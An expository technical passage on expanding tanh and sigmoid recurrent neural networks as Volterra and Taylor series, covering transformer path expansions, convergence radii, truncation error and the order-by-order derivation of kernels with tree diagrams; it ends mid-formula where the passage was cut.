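# Volterra and Taylor series expansions of nonlinear recurrences

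## Recurrent networks, path expansions and the obstacle of a nonlinear state update

A Volterra series writes the output of a system with memory as a sum of terms, each of which is a product of a few of the inputs received so far, scaled by a fixed coefficient. It extends the Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers, to systems whose output depends on a whole history of inputs. Recurrent neural networks are such systems because they carry a memory along a sequence, applying a nonlinear function to it at every step. The series can help explain how a network arrives at its output because each term can be examined separately, but a network with a nonlinear state update generally needs infinitely many terms.

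### The tanh recurrence

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the notes of a tune, one element per time step. Between steps it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which is all it retains of the sequence so far. Subakan and Smaragdis (2017), in *Diagonal RNNs in Symbolic Music Modeling*, write the simplest common design as follows, usually with tanh as the curve:

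h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input vector at step t, h_{t-1} is the previous hidden state, and h_t is the new one. The weight matrices W and U and the constant vector b are set by training and then stay the same at every time step. The weighted sum inside the brackets is called the pre-activation, and tanh is applied to each of its coordinates separately. The graph of tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero, almost straight for small values and nearly flat for large ones. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, tanh(1) is 0.762 and tanh(3) is 0.995. Its output is always between −1 and 1, so the state stays bounded however long the sequence runs. Some networks instead use the sigmoid, which has the same shape but runs from 0 to 1. A further layer usually turns h_t into a prediction, such as the next notes in a piece of music.

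The scalar case, in which the state and the input are single numbers, shows most of what matters about this equation. The recurrence is then h_t = tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t + b), where w is the weight on the previous state.

### Unrolling a linear recurrence

Suppose first that there is no curve. With A and B for the weight matrices, and no constant, the update is

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t

The same equation holds one step earlier, so one can substitute A h_{t-2} + B x_{t-1} for h_{t-1} and get h_t = A² h_{t-2} + A B x_{t-1} + B x_t. Repeating this back to the start of the sequence, with an initial state of zero, gives

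h_t = B x_t + A B x_{t-1} + A² B x_{t-2} + … + A^{t-1} B x_1

or, more briefly, the sum of A^k B x_{t-k} over all lags k from 0 to t − 1. Subakan and Smaragdis obtain the same sum for their tanh network by ignoring the curve for a moment, and they use it only for intuition.

Every term in this sum contains exactly one input. The matrix A^k B fully describes an input's effect on the state k steps later, and it does not depend on the other inputs. If A = 0.8 and B = 1, an input of 1 contributes 1 to the current state, 0.8 to the state one step later, 0.64 after two steps and 0.107 after ten. Deleting the input from ten steps ago therefore changes the state by 0.107 times that input, whatever the other inputs were. When the inputs are words from a fixed vocabulary, a table with a row for each word and a column for each lag could describe the network's whole behaviour.

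The table often has a simple structure too. *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs* (2022) treats the case where the input and output at each step are single numbers and A is diagonalisable, as almost every matrix is. The weight on an input k steps back is then a sum of terms w_i λ_i^k, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of A and the w_i are constants. A term with an eigenvalue of 0.99 still has about 37% of its original size after a hundred steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 fades within a few steps.

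Recent recurrent networks tend to use linear updates because they let a computer process a long sequence in parallel, although *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that this somewhat limits what the network can compute. The older tanh networks, whose updates are nonlinear, have no such convenient sum over paths.

### The path expansion of a transformer

Interest in writing networks as sums of interpretable terms comes largely from work on transformers. A path expansion rewrites a network's output as a sum of terms, each of which follows one route from an input to the output. Elhage and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 for a simplified transformer with only attention layers.

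A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The components in each layer read a token's vector and add their results to it. This running sum, called the residual stream, is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this additive structure as central to the study of these models' internals. In an attention-only transformer, the components are all attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

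Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the case of two layers with one head each. If W_1 and W_2 are the matrices of the two heads and W_U is the matrix at the top, the logits for a token vector x are

x W_U + x W_1 W_U + x W_2 W_U + x W_1 W_2 W_U

The first term is the direct path from the input to the output. The next two each pass through a single head. In the last term, the second head reads the first head's output, and the pair acts like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

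With 12 heads in each layer, the two-layer model still has a manageable number of routes. At each layer a route either skips the layer or goes through one of its heads, which makes 13 choices per layer and 13 × 13 = 169 routes in total. One of them skips both layers, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in each layer. In general, L layers of H heads have (1 + H)^L routes, so twelve layers of twelve heads would have about 23 trillion. Each route in the two-layer model is a product of known matrices, so a researcher can inspect it without running the model on any text.

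Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives a small example of what such a sum is good for. The model has one layer and two heads. It sees three names, one of which occurs twice, and has to output the name that occurs once. With a single head, a model of this kind gives each of the two candidates a probability of about one half. With two heads it is always right, and the separate contributions suggest why. One head adds something close to the sum of the right and the wrong name, and the other adds something close to the right name minus the wrong one. In the total, the wrong name roughly cancels. (The division of labour is not perfectly clean, since the second head's output also has some component along the sum.)

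The path expansion holds each head's attention weights constant at their values for a given text, which makes the rest of the computation linear. The weights actually depend on the text through a nonlinear function of the token vectors, so the expansion can miss a lot. When Adhikari trained a model with two layers of one head each on the same task, the first head influenced the second mainly by changing which tokens the second head gave weight to. The virtual-head term does not show this influence, because the expansion holds those weights constant. Full-size transformers also contain nonlinear layers, which the expansion cannot handle, but *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recovers approximate paths by replacing the nonlinear parts with truncated Taylor series.

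### Two steps of a tanh recurrence

The same obstacle appears in a recurrent network at the second time step. Take the scalar recurrence with w = 0.8, b = 0 and an initial state of zero. Then

h_1 = tanh(x_1)

h_2 = tanh(0.8 tanh(x_1) + x_2)

If h_2 were a sum of a contribution from x_1 and a contribution from x_2, one could measure each by switching the other input off, and the two measurements would add up. In the linear recurrence they do. In the tanh recurrence they do not:

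| x_1 | x_2 | Linear: 0.8 x_1 + x_2 | With tanh: h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.544 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.923 |

The two separate effects add up to 1.305, which is above tanh's upper bound of 1. The true value is 0.382 lower, and this difference can't be attributed to either input alone.

Nor can h_2 be written as a sum f(x_1) + g(x_2), with a separate function for each input. In such a sum, raising x_1 from 0 to 1 would change h_2 by the same amount for every value of x_2. Instead, it raises h_2 by 0.544 when x_2 is 0, by 0.161 when x_2 is 1, and by only 0.003 when x_2 is 3, where tanh is almost flat. In general, the rate at which x_2 alters the effect of x_1 is −2w h_2 (1 − h_2²)(1 − h_1²), which is zero only if w or h_2 is zero.

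One could also hold the nonlinear part constant, as with the transformer. For any particular input, tanh multiplies the pre-activation by some number, and fixing that number makes the recurrence linear. For x_1 = x_2 = 1, this method attributes 0.349 to x_1 and 0.574 to x_2, which add up to the state, 0.923. But the multiplier depends on both inputs, so these shares can be badly misleading. If x_2 is 3 instead, the method attributes 0.169 to x_1, although removing x_1 would change the state by only 0.003.

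The addition formula for tanh shows where the missing part is. If p = tanh(0.8 h_1) and q = tanh(x_2), then

h_2 = (p + q) / (1 + pq)

The numerator is the desired sum, p + q, but the denominator contains the product pq, in which one factor depends on x_1 and the other on x_2. Carrying out the division gives p + q − p²q − pq² + …, which is again a sum but now contains products of p and q. For x_1 = x_2 = 1, its running totals are 1.305, 0.765, 0.989 and 0.896, which alternate above and below the limit of 0.923 as they converge. Stopping after the first correction leaves an error of about 0.16.

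The third state is h_3 = tanh(0.8 tanh(0.8 tanh(x_1) + x_2) + x_3), so x_1 passes through tanh three times, x_2 twice and x_3 once. The last tanh acts on the sum of x_3 and 0.8h_2, and h_2 already contains the interaction between x_1 and x_2. By step 100, x_1 has passed through tanh 100 times, with a new input added before every pass except the first.

### Volterra's series

If the products will not go away, one can give them terms of their own. For a scalar recurrence this gives

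h_t = k_0 + Σ k_1(i) x_{t-i} + Σ k_2(i, j) x_{t-i} x_{t-j} + …

where the sums run over time lags. The order of a term is the number of inputs that it multiplies together, and the table of coefficients for one order, such as all the k_2(i, j), is a kernel. A linear recurrence is the special case in which only k_1 is present, with k_1(i) = A^i B. Boyd, Chua and Desoer (1984), in *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series*, prove that the series is a Taylor series in the full sense, with an entire input signal in the place of the single variable x.

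Vito Volterra published the idea in 1887. *Functional Expansions* (Dupire and Tissot-Daguette, 2022) reconstructs his derivation, in which he sampled the input at many moments, took an ordinary Taylor series in the sampled values, and let the samples become denser and denser. A recurrent network doesn't need this limit, because its inputs are already a finite list. In the usual short history, given for example in *Volterra model-based control for nonlinear systems via Carleman linearization* (Bhatt and Sharma, 2021), Norbert Wiener took up Volterra's work in 1942 and applied it to the analysis of systems. Mattera disputes this in *Exposure of Impact of Cyclostationarity Exploitation on Volterra System Identification* (2025), arguing that Wiener rediscovered the series for one particular electrical circuit and that his 1958 book still does not mention Volterra. Wiener himself contributed a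 way to measure an unknown system by driving it with random noise and averaging the response. His colleagues at MIT joined the two lines of work between 1958 and 1963, and the series became a standard engineering tool.

### Circuits

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally often describe their findings as circuits. This programme goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), which argued that studying the connections between a network's neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in its weights. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, or features that the network represents, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability, such as comparing two numbers, on a dataset of examples. Others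 trace how the network answered a particular query. In both cases, the claim should be testable. If the circuit produces the behaviour, disabling its parts should disrupt that behaviour, and disabling the rest of the network should mostly leave it unchanged.

The definition of a circuit requires a graph without loops, but a recurrent network contains one, so it must first be unrolled into a separate copy for every time step. In a linear recurrence, the unrolled graph reduces to one term per input, and finding a circuit might mean little more than finding the large entries of A^k B. In a tanh recurrence, the nearest equivalent is a handful of terms from the Volterra series. In one such term, for instance, the present input and the input from four steps ago jointly lower the state by a fixed multiple of their product. A person could read and check a short list of these terms. We therefore need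 to know why these expansions have so many terms, and whether a version with only a few of them still explains anything about the network.

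## Expanding tanh and the sigmoid around an operating point

One can derive a Volterra series from a tanh recurrence by replacing tanh at each step with a power series and multiplying out the terms. The point around which one expands tanh affects which products of inputs can occur and how large the inputs can be before the sum stops converging.

This operating point consists of a state h* and an input x*, usually chosen so that the network would stay at h* if it kept receiving x*. In symbols, h* = tanh(a), where a = W h* + U x* + b. Let u be the amount by which the actual pre-activation differs from a:

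u = W(h_{t-1} − h*) + U(x_t − x*)

The new state is then tanh(a + u), and h_t − h* is a series in u with no constant term. Its coefficients are the same at every time step because a is constant. In a network with many units, each unit has its own a, but tanh acts on each unit separately, so a one-variable expansion is enough.

### Taylor coefficients

The Taylor series of tanh at a is

tanh(a + u) = c_0 + c_1 u + c_2 u² + c_3 u³ + …

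where c_n is the nth derivative at a, divided by n!. All the derivatives follow from one rule, tanh' = 1 − tanh². Write t for tanh(a). The first derivative is 1 − t². Differentiating this gives −2t times the slope of tanh, which is −2t(1 − t²), and differentiating once more gives −2(1 − t²)(1 − 3t²). Dividing by 1, 2 and 6 produces the coefficients:

c_1 = 1 − t²

c_2 = −t(1 − t²)

c_3 = −(1 − t²)(1 − 3t²)/3

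To go further, one can put the series into both sides of tanh' = 1 − tanh² and match the powers of u. For n ≥ 1 this gives (n + 1)c_{n+1} = −(c_0 c_n + c_1 c_{n-1} + … + c_n c_0). At a = 0 the result is

tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − 17u⁷/315 + …

*Maclaurin Series and Laurent Series*, in NIST's reference work on mathematical functions, lists a series for the ordinary tangent with the same coefficients as the tanh series, except that every sign is positive. The signs differ because tanh(z) = −i tan(iz), where the factors of i reverse every second sign.

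The sigmoid needs no separate derivation, because sigmoid(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Its nth coefficient at a is the nth coefficient of tanh at a/2, divided by 2^{n+1}. With s = sigmoid(a), the first three are s(1 − s), s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)/2 and s(1 − s)(1 − 6s + 6s²)/6. At a = 0 the series is 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + u⁵/480 − …

### Bias and the even orders

At a = 0 the tanh series contains only odd powers, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Away from zero the even powers appear:

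| a | tanh(a) | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | −0.363 | −0.094 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | −0.320 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | −0.068 | 0.042 |

The second-order term lets two inputs interact as a pair. Suppose that u = p + q, where p comes from an earlier input, by way of the previous state, and q comes from the present one. The first-order term is c_1 p + c_1 q, which contains no product of p and q. The second-order term is c_2(p² + 2pq + q²), which includes the product 2c_2 pq, with one factor from each input. The third-order term contributes 3c_3(p²q + pq²), where one of the two inputs appears twice in each product. At a = 0, c_2 is zero, so two inputs can interact only through products of three or more factors. This is why the division at the end of the two-step example gave p + q − p²q − pq² + …, without a term in pq.

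A bias changes this by moving the operating point. In the scalar recurrence with w = 0.8 and zero input, a bias of 0.2 moves a from 0 to 0.666. The shift is more than three times the bias because the recurrence feeds the shifted state back into itself. At the new point, c_2 is almost at its largest size (0.385) and c_3 is close to zero. For p = q = 0.1, the joint effect of p and q differs from the sum of their separate effects by −0.0020 without the bias and −0.0075 with it, a ratio of about 4. For p = q = 0.01 the ratio is about 38, because a pair term shrinks with the square of the inputs and a triple term with the cube.

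Sigmoid networks operate away from the symmetric point even without a bias, because their states are always positive. With w = 0.8, b = 0 and zero input, the pre-activation settles at about 0.50, where the second-order coefficient is −0.029. A bias of −w/2 would return the pre-activation to zero.

Because tanh is an odd function, reversing the sign of every input to a network with no bias and a zero initial state reverses the sign of every state. Herteux and Räth (2020) prove this by induction in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*. All even-order Volterra kernels of such a network are therefore zero, and a linear output layer cannot restore them.

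Herteux and Räth observed the consequences in echo state networks, which have random, untrained recurrent weights and a trained output layer. They used these networks to predict the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system in three variables. The trained network reproduced both the real system and an upside-down copy of it, and its predictions could jump between the two. They jumped at least once in 82% of 1,000 runs of 500,000 steps each. When Herteux and Räth shifted the data to have zero mean, so that the copy overlapped the original, predictions stayed accurate for about 90 steps instead of about 400.

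They then compared four remedies. The two that worked best overall were adding a constant to the input and including squared states in the output layer. A mixture of odd and even activation functions also broke the symmetry fully. Adding a constant to the output did not, because it supplies only the order-zero Volterra term and leaves all the higher even orders at zero. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) describes the same symmetry in networks that run on their own predictions and presents adding biases to the input and output layers as customary.

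The missing pair term can also affect what a network learns. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without recurrence to add two numbers modulo 113. Either number alone gives no information about the answer, so the network has to combine them. It generalised very poorly to new pairs with tanh units, but did well with units that square their input, given a suitable weight decay (a penalty on large weights). By their analysis, the first-order terms drop out of the early training dynamics and the second-order term drives learning, but tanh has no second-order term at zero. This analysis applies only to small weights and activation functions that are smooth at zero, so it doesn't explain why ReLU units, which have a kink there, also generalised well.

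Tanh units can represent products approximately when a bias a moves their operating point away from zero. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, build an approximate multiplier for two small numbers p and q from four units, which receive p + q, −p − q, p − q and −p + q in addition to the bias. Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the others cancels the constant and first-order terms, leaving 8c_2 pq plus smaller terms, where c_2 is the second-order Taylor coefficient at a. For tanh with a = 0, this sum is zero for every p and q, so the units need a nonzero bias. With a = 0.66, dividing the sum by 8c_2 gives 0.055 for 0.2 × 0.3, and the relative error is smaller for smaller numbers.

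Units with different biases have different coefficients. In *Volterra Series for Analyzing MLP Based Phoneme Posterior Estimator*, Pinto, Sivaram and colleagues expand a speech-recognition network this way, with a separate polynomial for each hidden unit. They also give the formula for moving the centre of a series, in which every new coefficient depends on all the old ones of the same or higher order. Shifting a truncated series therefore gives the wrong coefficients. For instance, rewriting u − u³/3 around 1 gives linear and quadratic coefficients of 0 and −1, but the corresponding Taylor coefficients of tanh at 1 are 0.420 and −0.320.

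### The radius of convergence

A Taylor series of tanh can diverge even though tanh is smooth on the whole real line, because tanh has singularities in the complex plane. A Taylor series converges inside the largest circle around its centre that contains no singularity of the function, and diverges outside it.

Since tanh(z) = sinh(z)/cosh(z), its singularities are the zeros of cosh(z), which lie at ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. They are true poles: near iπ/2, as Wolfram's reference pages on mathematical functions show, tanh(z) grows like 1/(z − iπ/2). From a real centre a, the nearest poles lie a distance a along one axis and π/2 along the other. The radius of convergence is therefore

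√(a² + π²/4)

For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−z}), the denominator vanishes at ±iπ and at further odd multiples of iπ, which gives

√(a² + π²)

The radius of convergence at a = 0 is 1.571 for tanh and 3.142 for the sigmoid. It grows as the centre moves away from zero, but most of the added range is on the side farther from zero. Around a = 2, the tanh series has a radius of 2.543 and converges for pre-activations between −0.54 and 4.54, which excludes most of the negative half of the curve.

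These limits apply to u at a single step. Because u includes feedback from the previous state, the limit on the inputs to a whole sequence has to be worked out separately.

### Truncation and cancellation

Even well inside the radius, a truncated series can be inaccurate. These are the values at a = 0:

| u | tanh(u) | Cubic: u − u³/3 | Quintic: u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.463 |
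| 1 | 0.762 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.375 | 1.388 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.667 | 3.600 |

At u = 0.5 the cubic is wrong by less than 1%. At u = 1 it is 12% too low and reaches its peak. For larger u it falls while tanh continues to rise, so it gets the direction of an input's effect wrong. Past u = 1.73 its output also has the wrong sign.

Successive terms alternate in sign, and each is about (2u/π)² times the size of the one before it. At u = 0.5 this ratio is 0.10, so the later terms contribute little. At u = 1.5 the ratio is 0.91, and the terms begin 1.5, −1.125, 1.013, −0.922, 0.841. Because successive terms nearly cancel, the sum converges slowly to the true value of 0.905, and terms up to about order 90 are needed to bring the error below 0.01. At u = 2, outside the radius of convergence, the ratio is 1.62 and the error grows as terms are added, with running totals of 2, −0.667,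 3.6, −3.308 and 7.889.

This cancellation makes individual terms hard to interpret. At u = 1.5 the cubic term seems to lower the state by 1.125, more than the state's entire value. The term is correct, but most of it offsets neighbouring terms, so a large term is weak evidence that the corresponding product of inputs matters to the network.

No polynomial of any order can match the flat ends of tanh, because every non-constant polynomial grows without limit as its input does. In a recurrence, the error also carries into later steps. For u = 3, the cubic gives −6, while tanh gives 0.995. With w = 0.8 and no further input, the next pre-activation is −4.8, for which the cubic gives 32.

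Researchers who compute on encrypted or secretly shared data have the same problem, because their methods handle addition and multiplication much more easily than exponentials. *Online Efficient Secure Logistic Regression based on Function Secret Sharing* (2023) compares five replacements for the sigmoid. The first-order Taylor formula, 0.5 + 0.25x, had an average error of 0.82, while the other four had errors between 0.006 and 0.058. A constant guess of 0.5 would have done better, since it is never off by more than 0.5. The inputs must have reached far beyond the region where the formula holds; inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10 would produce almost exactly this error. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) avoids Taylor polynomials for this reason and uses a polynomial approximation designed for a wide range, −64 to 64.

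### Fixed and moving centres

The other way to keep u small is to move the centre along with the state. Given a guess at the full sequence of states, one can expand the update to first order around each guessed state, which gives a linear recurrence with a different matrix at every step. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that solving this recurrence, taking the solution as the next guess and repeating is Newton's method for finding the true states. It reaches them in at most T rounds for a sequence of T steps. Each round can be parallelized over the sequence because its recurrence is linear. *ParaRNN* (2025) applies the method to recurrent networks at the scale of language models.

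So a first-order expansion can reproduce a tanh network exactly if its centres are the network's own states, but its coefficients are then specific to one input sequence. In the two-step recurrence with w = 0.8 and b = 0, the first-order coefficient of x_1 in h_2 is w(1 − h_1²)(1 − h_2²). It is 0.8 around zero inputs, 0.050 around x_1 = x_2 = 1, and 0.001 around x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3. Each coefficient is accurate near the inputs where it was computed. If x_1 drops from 1 to 0.9 while x_2 stays at 1, the coefficient 0.050 gives a state of 0.918, which matches the true value to three decimal places. But, as with the fixed multipliers in the two-step example, x_1 has no single coefficient. A Volterra series avoids this by keeping one centre and representing interactions with higher-order terms.

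A compromise is to switch between several expansion points. Researchers often find a trained network's fixed points numerically and linearise around whichever is nearest to the current state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) found that this approximation drifts away from the network over many steps, so they could test it only one step ahead, restarting from the true state each time. They then trained a second, small network to choose an expansion point based on the current state. This version's error over whole trials was smaller than the nearest-point method's error over single steps, both in a task that required remembering three binary values and in one that required adding up one of two noisy signals.

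The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned centres, because Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent network together with its approximation and penalised differences between the two. In the memory task this changed the network's fixed points, so part of the improvement may have come from the network being easier to linearise. They also applied the method to recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The expansion points varied slightly there, but they gave the same linear system at every step of every trial, so a single fixed centre would have worked just as well.

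## Deriving the Volterra kernels of a tanh recurrence

With a single fixed centre, the Volterra kernels of a tanh network follow from its weights and the Taylor coefficients of tanh. One can compute them one order at a time, solving only a linear recurrence at each order.

### Kernels and their symmetry

Suppose that a network rests at its operating point, with state h* and input x*, until the inputs start to differ from x*. Write v_t = x_t − x* for the difference. In terms of these deviations, the Volterra series of a scalar recurrence is

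h_t = h* + Σ k_1(i) v_{t-i} + Σ k_2(i, j) v_{t-i} v_{t-j} + Σ k_3(i, j, l) v_{t-i} v_{t-j} v_{t-l} + …

Each lag ranges independently from 0 back to the first input. The kernels depend on the lags but not on t, because the weights are the same at every step and the starting state is a fixed point. When the inputs and states are vectors, each entry of k_n is a function that takes n input vectors, is linear in each, and returns a state vector. For n = 1, this function is a matrix. Cuchiero, Gonon and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete-time signatures and randomness in reservoir computing*, write the series in this vector form.

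Some researchers use the same formula, cut off at a finite order and lag, as a neural network layer. In *Volterra Neural Networks (VNNs)* (2019) and *KVNN* (2026), training adjusts the kernel entries directly as weights, whereas in a tanh network W, U and b determine them.

The kernels are not unique. Since v_t v_{t-1} and v_{t-1} v_t are the same product, the second-order sum contains it twice, with coefficients k_2(0, 1) and k_2(1, 0), and only their total affects the output. The symmetric kernel splits the total equally, so a total of −0.286 becomes −0.143 and −0.143, and swapping the lags leaves its value unchanged. The triangular kernel puts the whole −0.286 on the entry with its lags in increasing order and sets the other orderings to zero. Each triangular entry equals the corresponding symmetric entry times the number of different orderings of its lags, which is 2 for two different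 lags, 6 for three different lags, and 3 if exactly two of the three are equal.

The symmetric form is convenient for algebra, but the triangular form is easier to read because each product of inputs has a single coefficient. The kernels below are symmetric unless the text gives the total coefficient of a product.

### Uniqueness and the Taylor property

Apart from this freedom, a system has only one Volterra series around a given operating point. Boyd and colleagues prove that, for continuous-time systems with one input and one output, two convergent series give the same output for all sufficiently small inputs if and only if their symmetric kernels agree at every order.

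The proof rests on a way of isolating a single kernel entry. In discrete time, take k_3(0, 2, 5) as an example. Feed the network three separate deviations, of size α at lag 0, β at lag 2 and γ at lag 5. Then differentiate the output once with respect to each of the three sizes, and set all of them to zero. Terms of order one and two vanish because none of them contains all three sizes. Terms of order four and above vanish because at least one factor remains after differentiation, and that factor is now zero. Only the third-order terms in αβγ survive. There are six of them, one for each ordering of the lags, so the result is 6 k_3(0, 2, 5). In general,

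k_n(i_1, …, i_n) = (1/n!) × the nth derivative of h_t with respect to x_{t-i_1}, …, x_{t-i_n}

with the derivative taken at the operating point. These are the coefficients of a Taylor series in many variables, one for each past input, which is why Boyd and colleagues can treat a Volterra series as the Taylor series of the whole input-to-output map. They also construct Taylor series in continuous time that are not Volterra series, but judge them unimportant in engineering. No such gap exists for a recurrent network that has received finitely many inputs, because its state is then an ordinary function of finitely many numbers.

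Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019), in *Differentiable reservoir computing*, prove the corresponding discrete-time result for inputs with an infinite past. Their version for bounded inputs requires the sizes of all past deviations to have a finite sum, which is automatic if the network left its operating point a finite number of steps ago.

Because the kernels are unique, differentiating the nested tanh functions, measuring responses to small inputs and using the algebra below must all give the same numbers. But the uniqueness theorem requires two maps to agree on every small input, so a polynomial that matches the network only on the sequences in some dataset can have quite different coefficients.

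### Matching powers of the input

Direct differentiation quickly becomes unmanageable as the sequence grows. An easier method is to multiply all the input deviations by a number ε and sort the result by powers of ε. A product of n inputs picks up a factor of εⁿ, so the coefficient of εⁿ contains exactly the terms of order n. Let

x_t = x* + ε v_t

h_t = h* + ε h_t^{(1)} + ε² h_t^{(2)} + ε³ h_t^{(3)} + …

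where h_t^{(n)} is the order-n part of the state. The deviation of the pre-activation from its operating value a has parts of its own:

u_t^{(1)} = W h_{t-1}^{(1)} + U v_t

u_t^{(n)} = W h_{t-1}^{(n)} for n ≥ 2

The present input appears only at order one because it enters the pre-activation linearly. Let D_1, D_2 and D_3 be diagonal matrices holding each unit's Taylor coefficients c_1, c_2 and c_3 at its operating pre-activation. Then h_t − h* = D_1 u_t + D_2 u_t² + D_3 u_t³ + …, with powers taken coordinate by coordinate.

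Substituting the parts of u_t and collecting powers of ε gives the first three orders. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and A for the matrix D_1 W:

h_t^{(1)} = A h_{t-1}^{(1)} + D_1 U v_t

h_t^{(2)} = A h_{t-1}^{(2)} + D_2 (u_t^{(1)})²

h_t^{(3)} = A h_{t-1}^{(3)} + 2 D_2 (u_t^{(1)} ⊙ u_t^{(2)}) + D_3 (u_t^{(1)})³

The factor of 2 comes from the cross term 2ε³ u_t^{(1)} ⊙ u_t^{(2)} in (εu_t^{(1)} + ε²u_t^{(2)})². The fourth order adds D_2 (2u_t^{(1)} ⊙ u_t^{(3)} + (u_t^{(2)})²), 3D_3 (u_t^{(1)})² ⊙ u_t^{(2)} and D_4 (u_t^{(1)})⁴ to A h_{t-1}^{(4)}. Higher orders follow the same pattern. Finally, we set ε to 1.

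Every order obeys the same linear recurrence, with matrix A, and only the source term differs. At order one the source is the input, and at each later order it is a combination of products of lower-order terms already computed. The nonlinear problem therefore reduces to a sequence of linear ones. Unrolling each one, as for a linear network, gives h_t^{(n)} as the sum over m of A^m times the order-n source at step t − m.

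For the first order this gives k_1(i) = A^i D_1 U. This is the kernel of the linearised network, and Grigoryeva and Ortega obtain the same recursion by differentiating the update directly. For the second order, write the first-order pre-activation as a sum of B_i v_{t-i}, where B_0 = U and B_i = W A^{i-1} D_1 U for later lags. Then k_2(i, j), applied to two input vectors v and v', is

Σ A^m D_2 (B_{i-m} v ⊙ B_{j-m} v'), with m running from 0 to the smaller of i and j

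Here m is the number of steps since the two inputs were multiplied together. They cannot be multiplied before the more recent one arrives, so m is at most the smaller lag. The recurrence then carries their product forward as a single quantity, through the same A that carries the effect of one input. If the effect of a single input halves at every step, so does the effect of the product once it has formed.

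A linear output layer changes little, since it only multiplies every kernel by the output matrix.

This algebra assumes that the power series in ε converges to the true state for small enough ε. It does for a finite sequence, because h_t is a composition of finitely many tanh functions. For an infinite past, Grigoryeva and Ortega give a sufficient condition, which for tanh is that the norm of A (the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector) is below 1.

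### Tree diagrams

A tree diagram can represent the products in these equations. Each input is a branch that runs forward in time. Branches meet at nodes, where their values multiply, and a single branch leaves each node. The last branch ends at h_t.

A first-order term has one input and no meeting. It is an ordinary path, like those in the expansion of a transformer. A second-order term has one node of type D_2, where two branches meet. At third order there are two shapes. In one, three branches meet at a single D_3 node. In the other, two inputs meet at a D_2 node and their product later meets a third input at another D_2 node, as in this example:

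```
v_{t-3} ───┐
           ├── D_2 at step t-2 ───┐
v_{t-2} ───┘                      ├── D_2 at step t ─── h_t
                                  │
v_t ──────────────────────────────┘
```

The value of a tree is the product of all the factors along it. The input v_{t-2} enters its node through U, and the older v_{t-3} enters through B_1. The branch between the two nodes contributes WA, which carries the product two steps forward into the next pre-activation. In a network with many units, the full expansion must also specify the unit where each meeting happens, because D_2 multiplies values only within the same unit.

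Physicists and mathematicians have long used such diagrams for perturbation problems in mechanics, which they also solve order by order. *Quasi-periodic motions in dynamical systems* (2009) defines the value of a tree in the same way, as a product of "node factors" and "propagators", the factors attached to the lines. In the tanh recurrence, the matrices D_n provide the node factors and powers of A the propagators. *Asymptotic Expansion of the Homoclinic Splitting Matrix* (2007) builds the full series by repeatedly replacing the end of a branch with a whole tree, which corresponds to substituting lower orders into higher ones in the recurrence.

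That work counts two drawings as different if making them match requires swapping branches at a node. *Resonances within Chaos* (2011) likewise treats two trees as the same only if one can deform the first into the second without lines crossing. With this convention, the 2 in the third-order equation needs no special rule because it is the number of ways to draw the node. The tree above has two nodes with two different branches each, so it has four drawings, which contribute equally.

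Several trees can start from the same inputs. In the example, v_{t-3} and v_{t-2} could meet one step later, at step t − 1, or all three inputs could meet at a D_3 node at step t. The kernel entry is the sum of these trees' contributions. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to the sum and not to the separate trees, and two networks with different weights can have identical output kernels built from different trees. This matters when reading the expansion as a circuit, because each tree describes only one of the internal routes by which the network computes the input-output relationship that the kernel describes.

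### A scalar recurrence without a bias

For h_t = tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t) with zero input as the operating point, c_1 = 1, c_2 = 0 and c_3 = −1/3. The first and third orders are then

h_t^{(1)} = w h_{t-1}^{(1)} + x_t

h_t^{(3)} = w h_{t-1}^{(3)} − (1/3)(h_t^{(1)})³

and the second order is zero, as it has to be for an odd function. The first kernel is k_1(i) = w^i. Unrolling the third order gives

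k_3(i, j, l) = −(1/3) w^{i+j+l} Σ w^{−2m}, with m running from 0 to the smallest of i, j and l

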